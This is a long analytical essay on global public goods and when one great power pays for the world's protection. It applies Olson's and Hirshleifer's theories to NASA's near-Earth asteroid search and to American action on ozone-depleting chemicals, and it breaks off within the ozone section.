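# When One Great Power Pays for the World's Protection: Asteroids, Ozone, Smallpox, Soviet Weapons and the Question of AI

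## What it means for one state to protect everyone

Some dangers threaten every country. An asteroid could strike anywhere, a contagious disease crosses borders, and a stolen nuclear weapon could go off in any city. Guarding against these dangers costs money, and no world government exists to raise it through taxes. In several cases since the middle of the twentieth century, one powerful state, most often the United States, has paid a large part of the cost while other countries were protected and paid little or nothing. Economists and political scientists call such protection a global public good. A state would get this protection anyway if another state paid, so why would any state pay? The answer depends on who gains, how much they gain, and what kind of work the protection requires.

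### Public goods and free riding

A global public good is a benefit that reaches every country, that nobody can withhold from any of them, and that one country's use does not diminish. Economists call the last two properties non-excludability and non-rivalry. The usual example is a lighthouse, which Whiteside (2009) also uses in a review of *Why Cooperate?*. The light guides every passing ship, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it, and one ship's use leaves just as much for the next. *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, by Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, extends the definition to cover reach across rich and poor groups within countries and across generations.

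Few goods fit the definition perfectly. Whether a supplier can exclude people often depends on technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of cable television, which made it possible to charge for broadcasts. Exclusion can also depend on policy. Anyone with a receiver can use the American Global Positioning System, but until 2000 the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. A good that reaches everyone can also be worth more to some people than to others. The encyclopedia's example is the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet radiation and so benefits people with fair skin more than people with dark skin.

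Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. A potential contributor can reason that a modest contribution won't make an inadequate supply sufficient, and is unnecessary if the supply is already sufficient. David Hume observed in 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each knows that the project fails if he drops out. He thought a thousand neighbours could not agree to do so, because each would look for a pretext to leave the burden to the rest.

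Hume's argument doesn't rule out global protection, even with nearly two hundred countries, because countries are so unequal.

### When one member gains enough to pay for everything

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained when a group will get a public good even though each member pursues only its own interest. The most favourable case is what he called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from the good to supply it even if that member pays the full cost. In deciding whether to pay, the member weighs the cost against only its private benefit, which is the part of the total benefit that it receives itself.

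If the good costs *C* and is worth *V* to the whole group and *Vᵢ* to member *i*, the group is privileged when *Vᵢ* > *C* for at least one member. Olson also put the condition in terms of shares. If *Fᵢ* = *Vᵢ*/*V* is the member's share of the total benefit, the member gains by paying alone when *Fᵢ* > *C*/*V*. This is easier to satisfy when the member's share is large or the good costs little relative to its total value.

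Suppose three states value a certain protection at 60, 25 and 15, for a total of 100, and it costs 50. The first state gains 10 even if it pays the whole cost itself. Neither of the others would pay the full price, but once the first state does, they receive protection worth 25 and 15 for free. Olson's condition holds because the first state's share of the total benefit, 0.6, is greater than the ratio of cost to total value, 0.5.

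If the cost rises to 70, the three states together would still gain 30 from buying the protection, but the first state would lose 10 by paying alone, so no state does. The same problem arises at any cost between 60 and 100. The three could agree to split the 70 in proportion to their benefits, paying 42, 17.5 and 10.5, which would leave each better off. But the first and second states could manage without the third, since their combined benefit is 85, and the first and third could manage without the second, since theirs is 75. Each of the smaller states can therefore assume that it isn't needed, and if both hold out, the project fails. Such a group, which Olson called "intermediate", may or may not obtain the good, and cannot do so without some agreement or coordination. Olson expected that a very large group, where nobody notices whether any one member contributes, would not obtain the good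 at all without compulsion or separate rewards for those who pay.

Olson presumed that somebody in a privileged group would pay, but he did not claim it was certain. If the cost in the example fell to 20, both the first state (60) and the second (25) would gain by paying alone, so each might wait for the other. Olson thought it unlikely that everyone would keep making that mistake indefinitely. But Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, expects such goods to be undersupplied without coordination, because leaders would rather push the cost onto another country that can afford it. A cheap protection that several states could pay for can therefore be at more risk of delay than an expensive one with a single obvious payer.

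So far the protection has been all or nothing, but most real protection can be increased by degrees, with more telescopes, more vaccine, or more guards at more depots. Suppose the three states can buy protection in units that cost 35 each, that each additional unit is worth less than the one before, and that they always share the benefits in the same proportions.

| Unit | Value to all three | First state | Second state | Third state | Cost |
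|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| 2 | 70 | 42 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 35 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 35 |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 | 35 |
| 5 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 35 |

The first state buys only two units, because a third would cost it 35 and bring it only 30. No unit is worth its price to the second or third state. Nobody buys the third and fourth units, even though together they would cost 70 and bring the group 90. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) makes the same point with demand curves. Once the party with the strongest demand has bought the amount it wants, the others receive that amount too and have no reason to add to it.

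In general, a lone payer stops when its own share of the next unit's benefit falls to the cost of that unit, or *Fᵢ* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*, where *T* is the amount supplied. The group would benefit most if the payer continued until d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*. A payer with a share of 0.6 may stop while another dollar would still bring the group up to 1.67 dollars in benefits, and one with a share of 0.2 may stop while another dollar would still bring up to five. A privileged group therefore gets some protection, but usually too little, and the shortfall grows as the payer's share shrinks.

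The cost is also divided unevenly. In the table, the first state pays 70 for benefits of 102, a net gain of 32, while the second pays nothing and gains 42.5. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it helps explain why large countries seem to pay more than their share for bodies such as the United Nations and NATO.

### How individual efforts combine

Olson's arithmetic does not settle whether one state's money can physically protect everyone. Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983, corrected in 1985) showed that contributions can also combine in other ways, which create different incentives. The economist Scott Barrett applied the idea to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) and added cases in which protection consists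 of not doing something.

The supply of a **best-shot** good depends on the most successful effort: *X* = max *xᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is what state *i* contributes and *X* is what every state receives. Deflecting an asteroid is the standard example, because one successful interception protects the whole planet. One state can fully supply such a good alone if it has both the ability and the incentive.

Protection that one state can provide for everyone is in one respect easy to supply. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods*, a 2015 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, observes that rich countries have the most to lose economically from an impact and the most money to prevent one. But free riding can also be at its worst here. When efforts add up, a small state's contribution adds a little protection, but when only the best effort counts, a second-best effort adds none, so every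 state but one has reason to do nothing. Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is more severe for these "best-shot" goods than for goods that depend on the sum of contributions.

**Weakest link.** The supply of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution by any country: *X* = min *xᵢ*. Polio eradication is an example, since the virus can spread again from the last country where it circulates. A state that acts only within its own borders achieves nothing lasting, but it can pay for the work in other countries.

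Suppose the three states again face a total cost of 50, but it is now divided by place: 10 in the first state, 15 in the second and 25 in the third. The first two are willing to do their own part. The third is not, because its part would cost it 25 and bring it only 15, and its refusal ruins the result for everybody. The first state would gain 50 from success after paying for its own part, so it can easily afford to give the third state the missing 10, or even the whole 25. But it can't carry out the work without the third state's consent. For weakest-link goods, a willing payer therefore needs access as well as money, and a country at war or without a working government may be unable to grant it. Anomaly reports that Barrett concluded from this that a stable community of states could itself count as a collective good.

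Free riding is a smaller problem here than with other public goods. A country that neglects its part spoils the good for everyone, including itself, so no country can rely on the others' efforts alone.

**Aggregate effort.** The supply of an aggregate-effort good depends on the sum of all countries' efforts: *X* = Σ*xᵢ*. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an example. It is not a weakest-link problem, because the emissions of Monaco or Montenegro are too small to matter. A state acting alone can solve only its own part of the problem. If the first state in the example causes 30 per cent of some shared pollution and each unit removed is equally valuable, ending its own pollution brings it 30 per cent of 60, or 18. It will act alone if the clean-up costs less than 18, but the other 70 per cent of the pollution will remain. If the clean-up costs 20, the state will not act, although the three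 states together would gain 30.

**Mutual restraint.** Some protection depends on states not doing something they could do, such as testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A state acting alone can supply only its own restraint. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist and sociologist quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that everyone gains if all refrain from some act, but that one person who does it anyway gains far more than he loses through the slight damage to the community. Political theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, finds the dilemma already in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, though only as a game played once, and credits Hume with a less static account in which people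 also weigh future benefits.

Restraint differs from the other kinds because the state gives up something it could have had, rather than money. The sacrifice is greater if the state worries about relative gains, meaning gains measured against a rival's rather than against its own starting point, because the rival is still free to go ahead.

Experiments give this scheme some support. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute to a common good under the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory for all three rules when the second player could see what the first had done, but players who chose at the same time made only partial progress towards the ideal outcome. According to the Richmond Fed, Hirshleifer and Harrison also found that people contributed more to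 every kind of good than the simple theory predicts. Players in a laboratory aren't governments, and the experiments did not cover mutual restraint. Still, the difference between moving in turn and moving together is suggestive, because a state that commits itself openly and early removes other states' doubt about who will pay, though it also removes their reason to contribute.

### Paying alone, paying most and organising others

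Politicians and historians often describe a programme as "American-led", and the phrase can cover quite different arrangements.

Unilateral provision means that one state supplies a public good at its own expense, without waiting for others to contribute. The first state does this when the protection costs 50.

The leading contributor is the state that pays the most, though its share of the total may still be small. If one state gives 19 and nine others give 9 each, the leading contributor pays 19 per cent of the bill, and the programme would collapse on that money alone.

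Organising others means using persuasion, offers or threats to get them to pay or act. This can be cheap for the organiser. If the protection costs 70, the first state could promise 50 on condition that the other two contribute the remaining 20 between them. All three could then be better off, and the first state's offer and bargaining would be as decisive as its money.

The three can overlap, and financial accounts alone won't always separate them. If the first state pays 55 of the 70, it covers nearly four fifths of the cost and seems to be paying almost alone, even though it would have refused the full bill. Nor does a shared bill prove that the largest payer needed the others. Olson noted that even a privileged group may agree to spread the cost more widely or to raise the level of supply. A better test is whether the state would have gone ahead if nobody else had contributed. Evidence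 for this is often indirect, such as whether the state committed money before others did and whether it carried on when they fell short.

In international relations theory, *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) makes a similar distinction between "benevolent" and "coercive" versions of the idea that a dominant state makes cooperation possible. In the benevolent version, as *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* summarises it, a state with preponderant resources provides public goods to all the others. In the coercive version, it uses its power to make them contribute. Because one version is about paying and the other about organising, evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

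### Dominant powers and their motives

The idea Snidal examined goes back to the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. In a study of the depression of the 1930s, and again in *International Public Goods without International Government* (1986), Kindleberger treated the stability of the world economy as a public good and argued that, if anyone provides it, one country will do so by taking responsibility for it. Supporters pointed to the unusually open trade of the late 1800s, when Britain was by far the most powerful state, and of the mid-1900s, when the United States was. In Olson's terms, a dominant power turns the society of states into a privileged group.

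The main objection is that dominance makes a state able to pay for protection but not necessarily willing. Olson's condition compares the cost of the good with its value to the payer, and does not include the payer's wealth. If the first state in the example were ten times as rich as the other two together but valued the protection at 40, it would still not spend 50 on it. Wealth often raises the private benefit, because a rich country has more to lose, but not reliably, and the effect varies from one danger to another. Kindleberger's own history supports the objection, since it holds that the depression of the 1930s was so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States could but was unwilling to.

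*Theory and the application of hegemonic power* makes the related criticism that theories of this kind have not explained how policy-makers in dominant states actually behave. The criticism seems fair, because "the first state values the protection at 60" is shorthand for a process in which officials estimate a danger, legislators compare it with other claims on the budget, and voters may never have heard of it. A government may not fund a protection even when it is worth far more to the country's people than it costs.

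Snidal doubted an assumption that both versions of the theory require, that states cannot act collectively without a dominant leader. At a cost of 70, the first two states in the example could strike a bargain without either dominating the other. Because a dominant power may fail to pay and a few middling powers may succeed without one, Kindleberger's claim is best treated as a hypothesis to check against each danger separately.

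### The cases

The search for near-Earth objects comes closest to a good that one state can supply alone, and the United States has paid for most of it. These objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within about 30 million miles of Earth's orbit. Protecting the ozone layer required many countries to cut their use of certain industrial chemicals, and the United States was both a large polluter and an early leader. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country where the disease remained, and both Cold War superpowers supported the effort. Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), the American programme that began with the Nunn–Lugar amendment of 1991, paid to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction on the territory of a former enemy. The United States has also worked to remove highly enriched uranium (HEU) from other countries. HEU contains at least 20 per cent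 of the isotope uranium-235, and some forms can go directly into a bomb. Advanced artificial intelligence is the unsettled case, because a leading state could pay for some protections against its dangers, but others would require that state to restrain itself.

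## Protection that one effort can supply: the search for dangerous asteroids

Defence against asteroids requires finding them and changing the course of any that would hit Earth. Deflection is a pure best-shot good, and detection is nearly one, because astronomers need to discover each object only once. The United States, through NASA, has paid for nearly all the discoveries so far. It met its first discovery target about two years late and missed its second by a wide margin.

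### From a moving dot to a warning

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in one night. An asteroid shifts slightly against the stars from one picture to the next. Pan-STARRS, a survey in Hawaii, typically takes four 45-second exposures 20 minutes apart, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. Software then picks out the points that have moved.

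The survey sends the positions to the Minor Planet Center, a clearing house at the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory in Massachusetts. The center's computers compare them with the orbits of known objects. If an object matches none of these, the computers estimate the chance that it is a near-Earth object and post likely candidates on a public web page within minutes, as the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) describes. Other observatories can then look for the object before it fades or moves out of view.

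This follow-up matters because an asteroid's positions on a single night fit many possible orbits, and each later observation rules some of them out. In 2008 the Catalina Sky Survey, which then had telescopes in Arizona and Australia, discovered a small asteroid and worked out that it would hit Sudan within 19 hours.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California calculates a more precise orbit, and its Sentry software checks for possible collisions over the next hundred years. The result is a probability because some uncertainty about the orbit always remains. When a collision is possible, Earth lies within the long, narrow region where the object could be on a future date. New observations shorten this region. As long as Earth remains inside, it takes up a larger share of the region, so the probability of impact rises. Usually the region then shrinks until it no longer includes Earth,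 and the probability falls sharply. For the asteroid 2024 YR4, it fell from 3.1 per cent to 0.0004 per cent in February 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection*.

A formal warning goes out when an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth. *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit of the whole programme by NASA's Office of Inspector General, describes the procedure. NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office alerts the agency's leaders, who inform the White House, Congress and other departments. An international network that NASA coordinates alerts the United Nations.

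### Why one catalogue serves every country

An American government that wanted to protect only Americans would still have to catalogue asteroids for the whole world. Earth turns as an asteroid approaches, so where it hits depends on exactly when it arrives. Astronomers can predict that time only once they know the orbit very well, so they cannot limit the search to asteroids that threaten one country.

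NASA could in principle keep the results secret, so the catalogue is open partly because of policy, as the civilian GPS signal is. But secrecy would also hurt the United States, because observers abroad can't help confirm an American discovery if nobody tells them where to look. In *From Detection to Deflection*, his testimony to Congress, the Minor Planet Center's director said the centre receives more than 50 million observations a year from over 2,600 observatories in 80 countries (Payne, 2025).

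Landis and his co-authors credited NASA-funded efforts with more than 98 per cent of discoveries at a time when astronomers knew of just over 30,000 near-Earth objects. *Statement of Dr. Nicola J. Fox* (Fox, 2025), testimony by NASA's head of science, put the share at 96 per cent. The total has kept growing, and ESA, the European Space Agency, listed 43,112 near-Earth asteroids on 16 November 2026. Both percentages count only first sightings, not the follow-up observations needed to establish reliable orbits. The United States comes close to providing discovery alone, but in follow-up it is the leading contributor to a shared effort. It also relies on other countries to host telescopes, such as those it funds in Chile and South Africa.

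Detection doesn't fit the best-shot formula exactly. The Catalina Sky Survey's *Discovery Statistics* says that no single project or site could find every object. Suppose two independent surveys can each detect half of all dangerous asteroids. Together they find three quarters, because half of what the second detects is already in the catalogue. That is more than either finds alone but less than the sum of the two. Ground-based telescopes add less than this to one another because they share blind spots. None can see well towards the Sun, and all have difficulty detecting dark objects. One state can still supply the good alone if it pays for enough telescopes of different kinds.

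### Two goals set by Congress

In the early 1990s, at Congress's request, NASA drew up a plan for a network of six new telescopes. They would have cost about $50 million to equip and $10 million to $15 million a year to run, but the network was never built. In 1998, four years after the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter, Congress directed NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 1 km across within ten years. An impact by an object of that size would be catastrophic worldwide. NASA modified older, little-used telescopes for the search and reached the goal at the end of 2010.

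By then Congress had set a harder goal. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 required NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region. These asteroids are much fainter than the larger kind, and there are far more of them. The counts below come from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

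| Size | Goal | Found | Estimated still to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km or more | 90% by 2008 | 874 | 50 | about 95% |
| 140 m or more | 90% by 2020 | 11,373 | 14,000 | about 45% |

The second share rose from 24 per cent in September 2014 to about 45 per cent in April 2025, or roughly two percentage points a year. At that pace NASA would reach 90 per cent in the late 2040s.

NASA plans to speed up the search with the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect the heat of asteroids rather than the sunlight they reflect, so it can pick out dark objects. It can also search parts of the sky that the Sun's glare hides from telescopes on the ground. In *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, Mainzer (2025), the mission's leader, expects the search to reach 90 per cent within 10 to 12 years of the telescope's deployment. If it launches by June 2028,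 the search would reach that level in about 2040, two decades after the legal deadline. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began its main survey in July 2026, will add many discoveries.

### What deflection adds

According to SciTechDaily, meeting the survey goal would cut the risk of an "unwarned" impact to 1 per cent of its level before the search. Finding an asteroid does not stop it, so whether the warning saves lives depends on how people can respond.

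If the object is small, people warned of the impact can leave the area or stay away from windows. In 2013 an 18-metre object exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, blowing out windows and injuring more than 1,000 people. For an object of a few hundred metres, a government might have to evacuate a whole region. Nobody can evacuate the planet, so if the largest objects can't be deflected, a warning gives people little more than time to build shelters and store food.

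NASA tested one method of deflection in 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one about 7 million miles from Earth. Fox reported that the collision changed the time Dimorphos takes to orbit the larger asteroid by over 30 minutes. Engineers have also proposed pulling an asteroid gently off course with a spacecraft's gravity, pushing it with a beam of ions, or setting off a nuclear explosion, but NASA has demonstrated only the collision.

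All of these methods depend on early detection. Changing an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres per second shifts its position by about 6,300 km over ten years, roughly Earth's radius. This estimate ignores the shape of the orbit, which often makes the shift larger. With one year's notice, the push would have to be ten times as strong. NASA would also need time to build and launch a spacecraft, since DART was a single test and no interceptor is ready. The Washington Times (2026) described a continuing "gap in defensive readiness".

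### The payer's calculation

To meet Olson's condition for a privileged group, the protection must be worth its cost to the United States alone. Testing this requires a money value for American lives. When US agencies assess safety rules, they use the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation put at $13.7 million for 2024. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average.

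The calculation also depends on how often impacts happen and how many people they would kill. NASA publishes rough estimates of the frequency, but nobody knows the number of deaths, so the two death tolls below are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Impact by an object of 1 km or more | once in 700,000 years | NASA estimate |
| Americans killed | 34 million | assumption: a tenth of the population |
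| Impact by an object of 140 m or more | once in 20,000 years | NASA estimate |
| Chance that it hits US territory | 2% | US share of Earth's surface |
| Americans killed by such a hit | 1 million | assumption |
| Value of a statistical life | $13.7 million | Department of Transportation |
| Budget for observations, 2025 | $41 million | NASA Office of Inspector General |

The second death toll, one million, is probably too high for an object near the 140-metre threshold. The inspector general's audit describes an asteroid of 50 to 200 metres that passed inside the Moon's orbit in 2020 and could have levelled buildings more than 20 km from the point of impact. At average American population density, about 45,000 people live within 20 km of a point. The higher figure allows for impacts on cities and for the larger objects in the class.

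Before the search began, large asteroids alone caused an expected 49 or so American deaths a year (34 million divided by 700,000). If each death prevented is valued at $13.7 million, removing that risk would have been worth about $670 million a year, 16 times the 2025 observations budget. Even if such an impact killed only one American in a hundred, it would have been worth $67 million a year. The first search therefore passes Olson's test easily, provided that a warning leads to action. Its benefit is the expected loss multiplied by the share of objects found in time and by the chance that deflection or evacuation prevents the deaths. With 90 per cent found and an even chance of successful deflection, the $670 million becomes about $300 million, most of which would be lost if there were no means of deflection.

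The benefits and costs of the remaining search are much closer. About 5 per cent of the large objects are still undiscovered, which leaves Americans with a risk valued at some $36 million a year. Asteroids of 140 metres or more that hit US territory would kill one American a year on average, and 55 per cent of these objects are undiscovered, which adds about $7.5 million. The total of roughly $44 million a year barely exceeds the observations budget, which excludes the $1.6 billion NEO Surveyor telescope. But a catalogue remains useful after the search ends. If it removes $44 million of risk every year for a century, it is worth about $1.4 billion today at a discount rate of 3 per cent, so the telescope roughly breaks even.

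That estimate is too high in assuming perfect deflection, but it also leaves out property damage, injuries, tsunamis from ocean impacts and the collapse of trade and farming after a large impact, all of which would raise it. In February 2025 Jared Isaacman, then the likely next head of NASA, called planetary defence "disproportionately underfunded" for the risks involved, in a post quoted in The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025).

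The search is clearly worth its cost to the world as a whole. About one person in 24 is American, so if every life counts equally, the global benefit is many times the American one. By Olson's reasoning, a country that counted only its own citizens' lives could stop paying when another dollar would still buy the world up to 24 dollars' worth of protection.

### Why NASA missed the second deadline

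Congress had already required the search by law, so a narrow private benefit can't fully explain the slow progress. Mainzer attributes it to technology, because nobody had deployed telescopes sensitive enough to spot enough faint, distant asteroids. But the telescopes were missing mainly for lack of money. In the United States, one kind of law sets an agency's goals and another provides its funds. The National Research Council found that in the five years after the 2005 Act, the administration budgeted no new money for the goal, Congress approved none, and NASA made little progress.

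Planetary defence also had a weak position inside NASA. It belongs to the science directorate, where it competes with missions such as the Mars rovers. The auditors found evidence that the survey for dangerous asteroids had been at a disadvantage because it provides a public service, whereas those missions answer scientific questions. As of May 2025 the Planetary Defense Coordination Office had one full-time civil servant, plus a contractor and part-time staff. Its predecessor had also depended on a single official in 2014. Two internal reviews in 2023 identified the staffing problem, but neither led to changes.

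Delay then raised the cost of NEO Surveyor. In 2021 NASA expected the mission to cost up to $991 million and to launch in 2026. NASA projected that the project would need $174.2 million in the 2023 budget year, but it received $90 million, so managers had to spread the work over a longer period and renegotiate contracts. By November 2022 the estimate had reached $1.6 billion, with a launch by June 2028. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2026 that the project was still within the revised cost and schedule but had thin reserves and problems with its detectors and test facility. GAO listed no international partners for the project, so no other agency's contribution could make up for a shortfall in NASA's. NASA (2026) announced in October that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready.

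Most Americans support the search, so voter opposition didn't cause the delay. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 60 per cent said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12 per cent for sending people to the Moon. Yet planetary defence received less than 1 per cent of NASA's 2024 budget. Public support is probably broad but weak, because a successful search mostly finds that no asteroid is going to hit Earth, and few people will change their vote over a late asteroid catalogue. When NASA missed the deadline, Congress told it to give NEO Surveyor priority and to report every year until it reaches the goal.

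### Could a deflector become a weapon?

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a state able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Large objects very rarely hit Earth, but near misses are common, so an attacker would have more asteroids to choose from than a defender would need to deflect. In the year to August 2025, NASA counted 172 asteroids that passed closer than the Moon, though most were small. If misuse were more likely than a natural impact, a standing deflection system would make everyone less safe.

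The usual reply is that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. A defender has to shift the object by about one Earth radius, in almost any direction. An attacker who starts with an asteroid that will pass at the Moon's distance has to shift it by about 60 Earth radii and aim precisely to hit a chosen country. The attack would take years, and astronomers around the world could see the orbit change. Any state that could do this could probably also build nuclear missiles, which would arrive within an hour.

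This reply works better against a government that wants to win a war than against one that is reckless or willing to destroy itself. It is also weaker for the closest passes. The asteroid Apophis will come within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029, and a shift of about five Earth radii would turn such a pass into a hit. But very few objects of that size come so close, and astronomers watch those few carefully.

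An honest attempt at deflection could also cause harm. A push that is too weak might move the point of impact from one country to another, and the second country would have good reason to object beforehand. Other states therefore have an interest in who controls the technology. The space journalist Leonard David has raised the possibility that planetary defence could pass from NASA to the US Space Force, which has a much larger new budget. The move might bring in more money, but would make it harder to persuade rivals that the system is purely defensive. Waiting to build a deflector until astronomers find a threat would reduce the danger of misuse, but would use up years of warning time. Waiting is safer the earlier the search finds an object.

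## Worth doing alone but not enough alone: the ozone layer

A country that pays for the whole asteroid search gets the whole catalogue, whereas the United States could not have protected the ozone layer alone. The US government estimated that the country would gain far more than it spent by cutting its use of ozone-destroying chemicals, even if no other country did the same. But if only the United States had acted, the ozone layer in 2100 would have been in almost the same state as if nobody had.

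### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. It occurs mainly in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins 10 to 15 km up. There is so little of it that at sea-level pressure it would form a layer about 3 mm thick (Nangle, *Stratospheric Ozone*, 1989). It absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Sunlight constantly makes and splits ozone, and without interference the two processes roughly balance.

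Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, corrode metal or poison people, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans, plastic foam and solvents. Because they are so stable, rain and soil don't remove them from the lower air, and over the years they drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), passes it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), and can then destroy more ozone. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which does even more damage.

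CFCs last for up to 120 years and mix evenly through the world's air, so a kilogram does the same harm wherever it escapes. That makes the ozone layer an aggregate-effort good. Small cuts achieve little, because the gases pile up. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) of the treaty rules that emissions of CFC-11, one of the two main types, would have to fall by 80 per cent just to stop its concentration from rising.

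### From spray cans to a treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. The United States then accounted for nearly half of world use, and more than half of its output of the two main CFCs went into spray cans. American shoppers reacted before their government did, soon cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In 1977 Congress authorised EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency did not have to wait for proof. In 1978 EPA and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFCs from all but essential sprays. Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden also imposed bans, while the European Community settled for cutting its aerosol use by 30 per cent.

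American output of the two main CFCs fell from 376 million kg in 1974 to about 217 million kg in 1985. Over roughly the same period, total output reported by companies across the non-communist world fell only from 813 million to 703 million kg. Output outside the United States therefore grew by about 50 million kg, offsetting nearly a third of the American cut.

American policy then stalled. In 1980 EPA gave notice that it was considering limits on other uses, but Ronald Reagan won the presidency that year and the plan did not advance. In 1982 American delegates at international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. In 1983, after EPA got a new head, the United States began asking other countries to ban CFC sprays as it had. European governments refused, and the talks were deadlocked through 1984.

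New evidence, including the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, strengthened the case for much deeper cuts. In November 1986 the State Department proposed a freeze followed by reductions of 20, 50 and finally 90 per cent (Militello, *The Battle of Montreal*, 2019). Other accounts put the last figure at 95 per cent.

That proposal split Reagan's Cabinet. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, led a group that questioned the science and opposed any cut beyond 20 per cent. The State Department and EPA wanted at least 50 per cent, and the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for the same minimum. In June 1987 Reagan approved every option the two agencies supported. At Montreal that September, the Americans demanded near-elimination, the Europeans offered a freeze, and the negotiators settled on a 50 per cent cut in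 CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons.

The United States was the chief organiser of this agreement, but it did not pay for everyone. EPA put the American cost at $21 billion up to 2075. Sunstein's rough estimate of the world cost, based on a 1997 Canadian study, is $235 billion up to 2060. The two estimates use different assumptions, and governments tightened the treaty in the time between them, but the figures suggest that other countries bore most of the cost.

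### What acting alone would have bought

The EPA compared the treaty with a case in which the United States made the same cuts and no other country did anything. The dollar figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States, while the ozone loss figures are worldwide.

| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
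| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2025 | 4.6% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2075 | 50% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

(Sunstein, who took the figures from a book by Scott Barrett, gives 10.4 per cent for American action in 2050.)

Almost all of the benefit comes from preventing deaths from skin cancer. EPA valued each life at $3 million and counted Americans born before 2075. On these figures, the United States easily met Olson's condition for a privileged group, since its private benefit from acting alone was 65 times the cost. But acting alone would only have delayed ozone depletion. Other countries' participation was worth a further $2.2 trillion to Americans and added nothing to their costs, so the United States had a strong reason to organise others as well as to act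 itself.

American cuts alone could not have lowered world output for long, because use was growing elsewhere. In the mid-1980s the United States made about 31 per cent of the reported output of the two main CFCs. If it had stopped production altogether and output in the other countries had grown by 2.5 per cent a year, roughly the rate that the EPA projected for the world, that growth would have replaced the lost American output in about 15 years.

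### How a delay can be worth a trillion dollars

Without controls, the projected ozone loss reaches 50 per cent by 2075. With American action alone, it reaches 49 per cent by 2100, so the United States would have delayed nearly the same loss by about 25 years. That delay would still be valuable because skin cancer depends on how much ultraviolet light people absorb over their lives, and therefore on the ozone loss added up over all the years, not only the level at the end.

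Linear interpolation between the projections for 2000, 2025, 2050, 2075 and 2100 gives a rough total for ozone loss, measured in percentage points multiplied by years. The total is about 2,400 without controls, 1,650 with American action alone and 160 with the treaty. Acting alone therefore avoids about a third as much loss as the treaty does. In EPA's dollar figures, it brings 38 per cent of the treaty's benefit.

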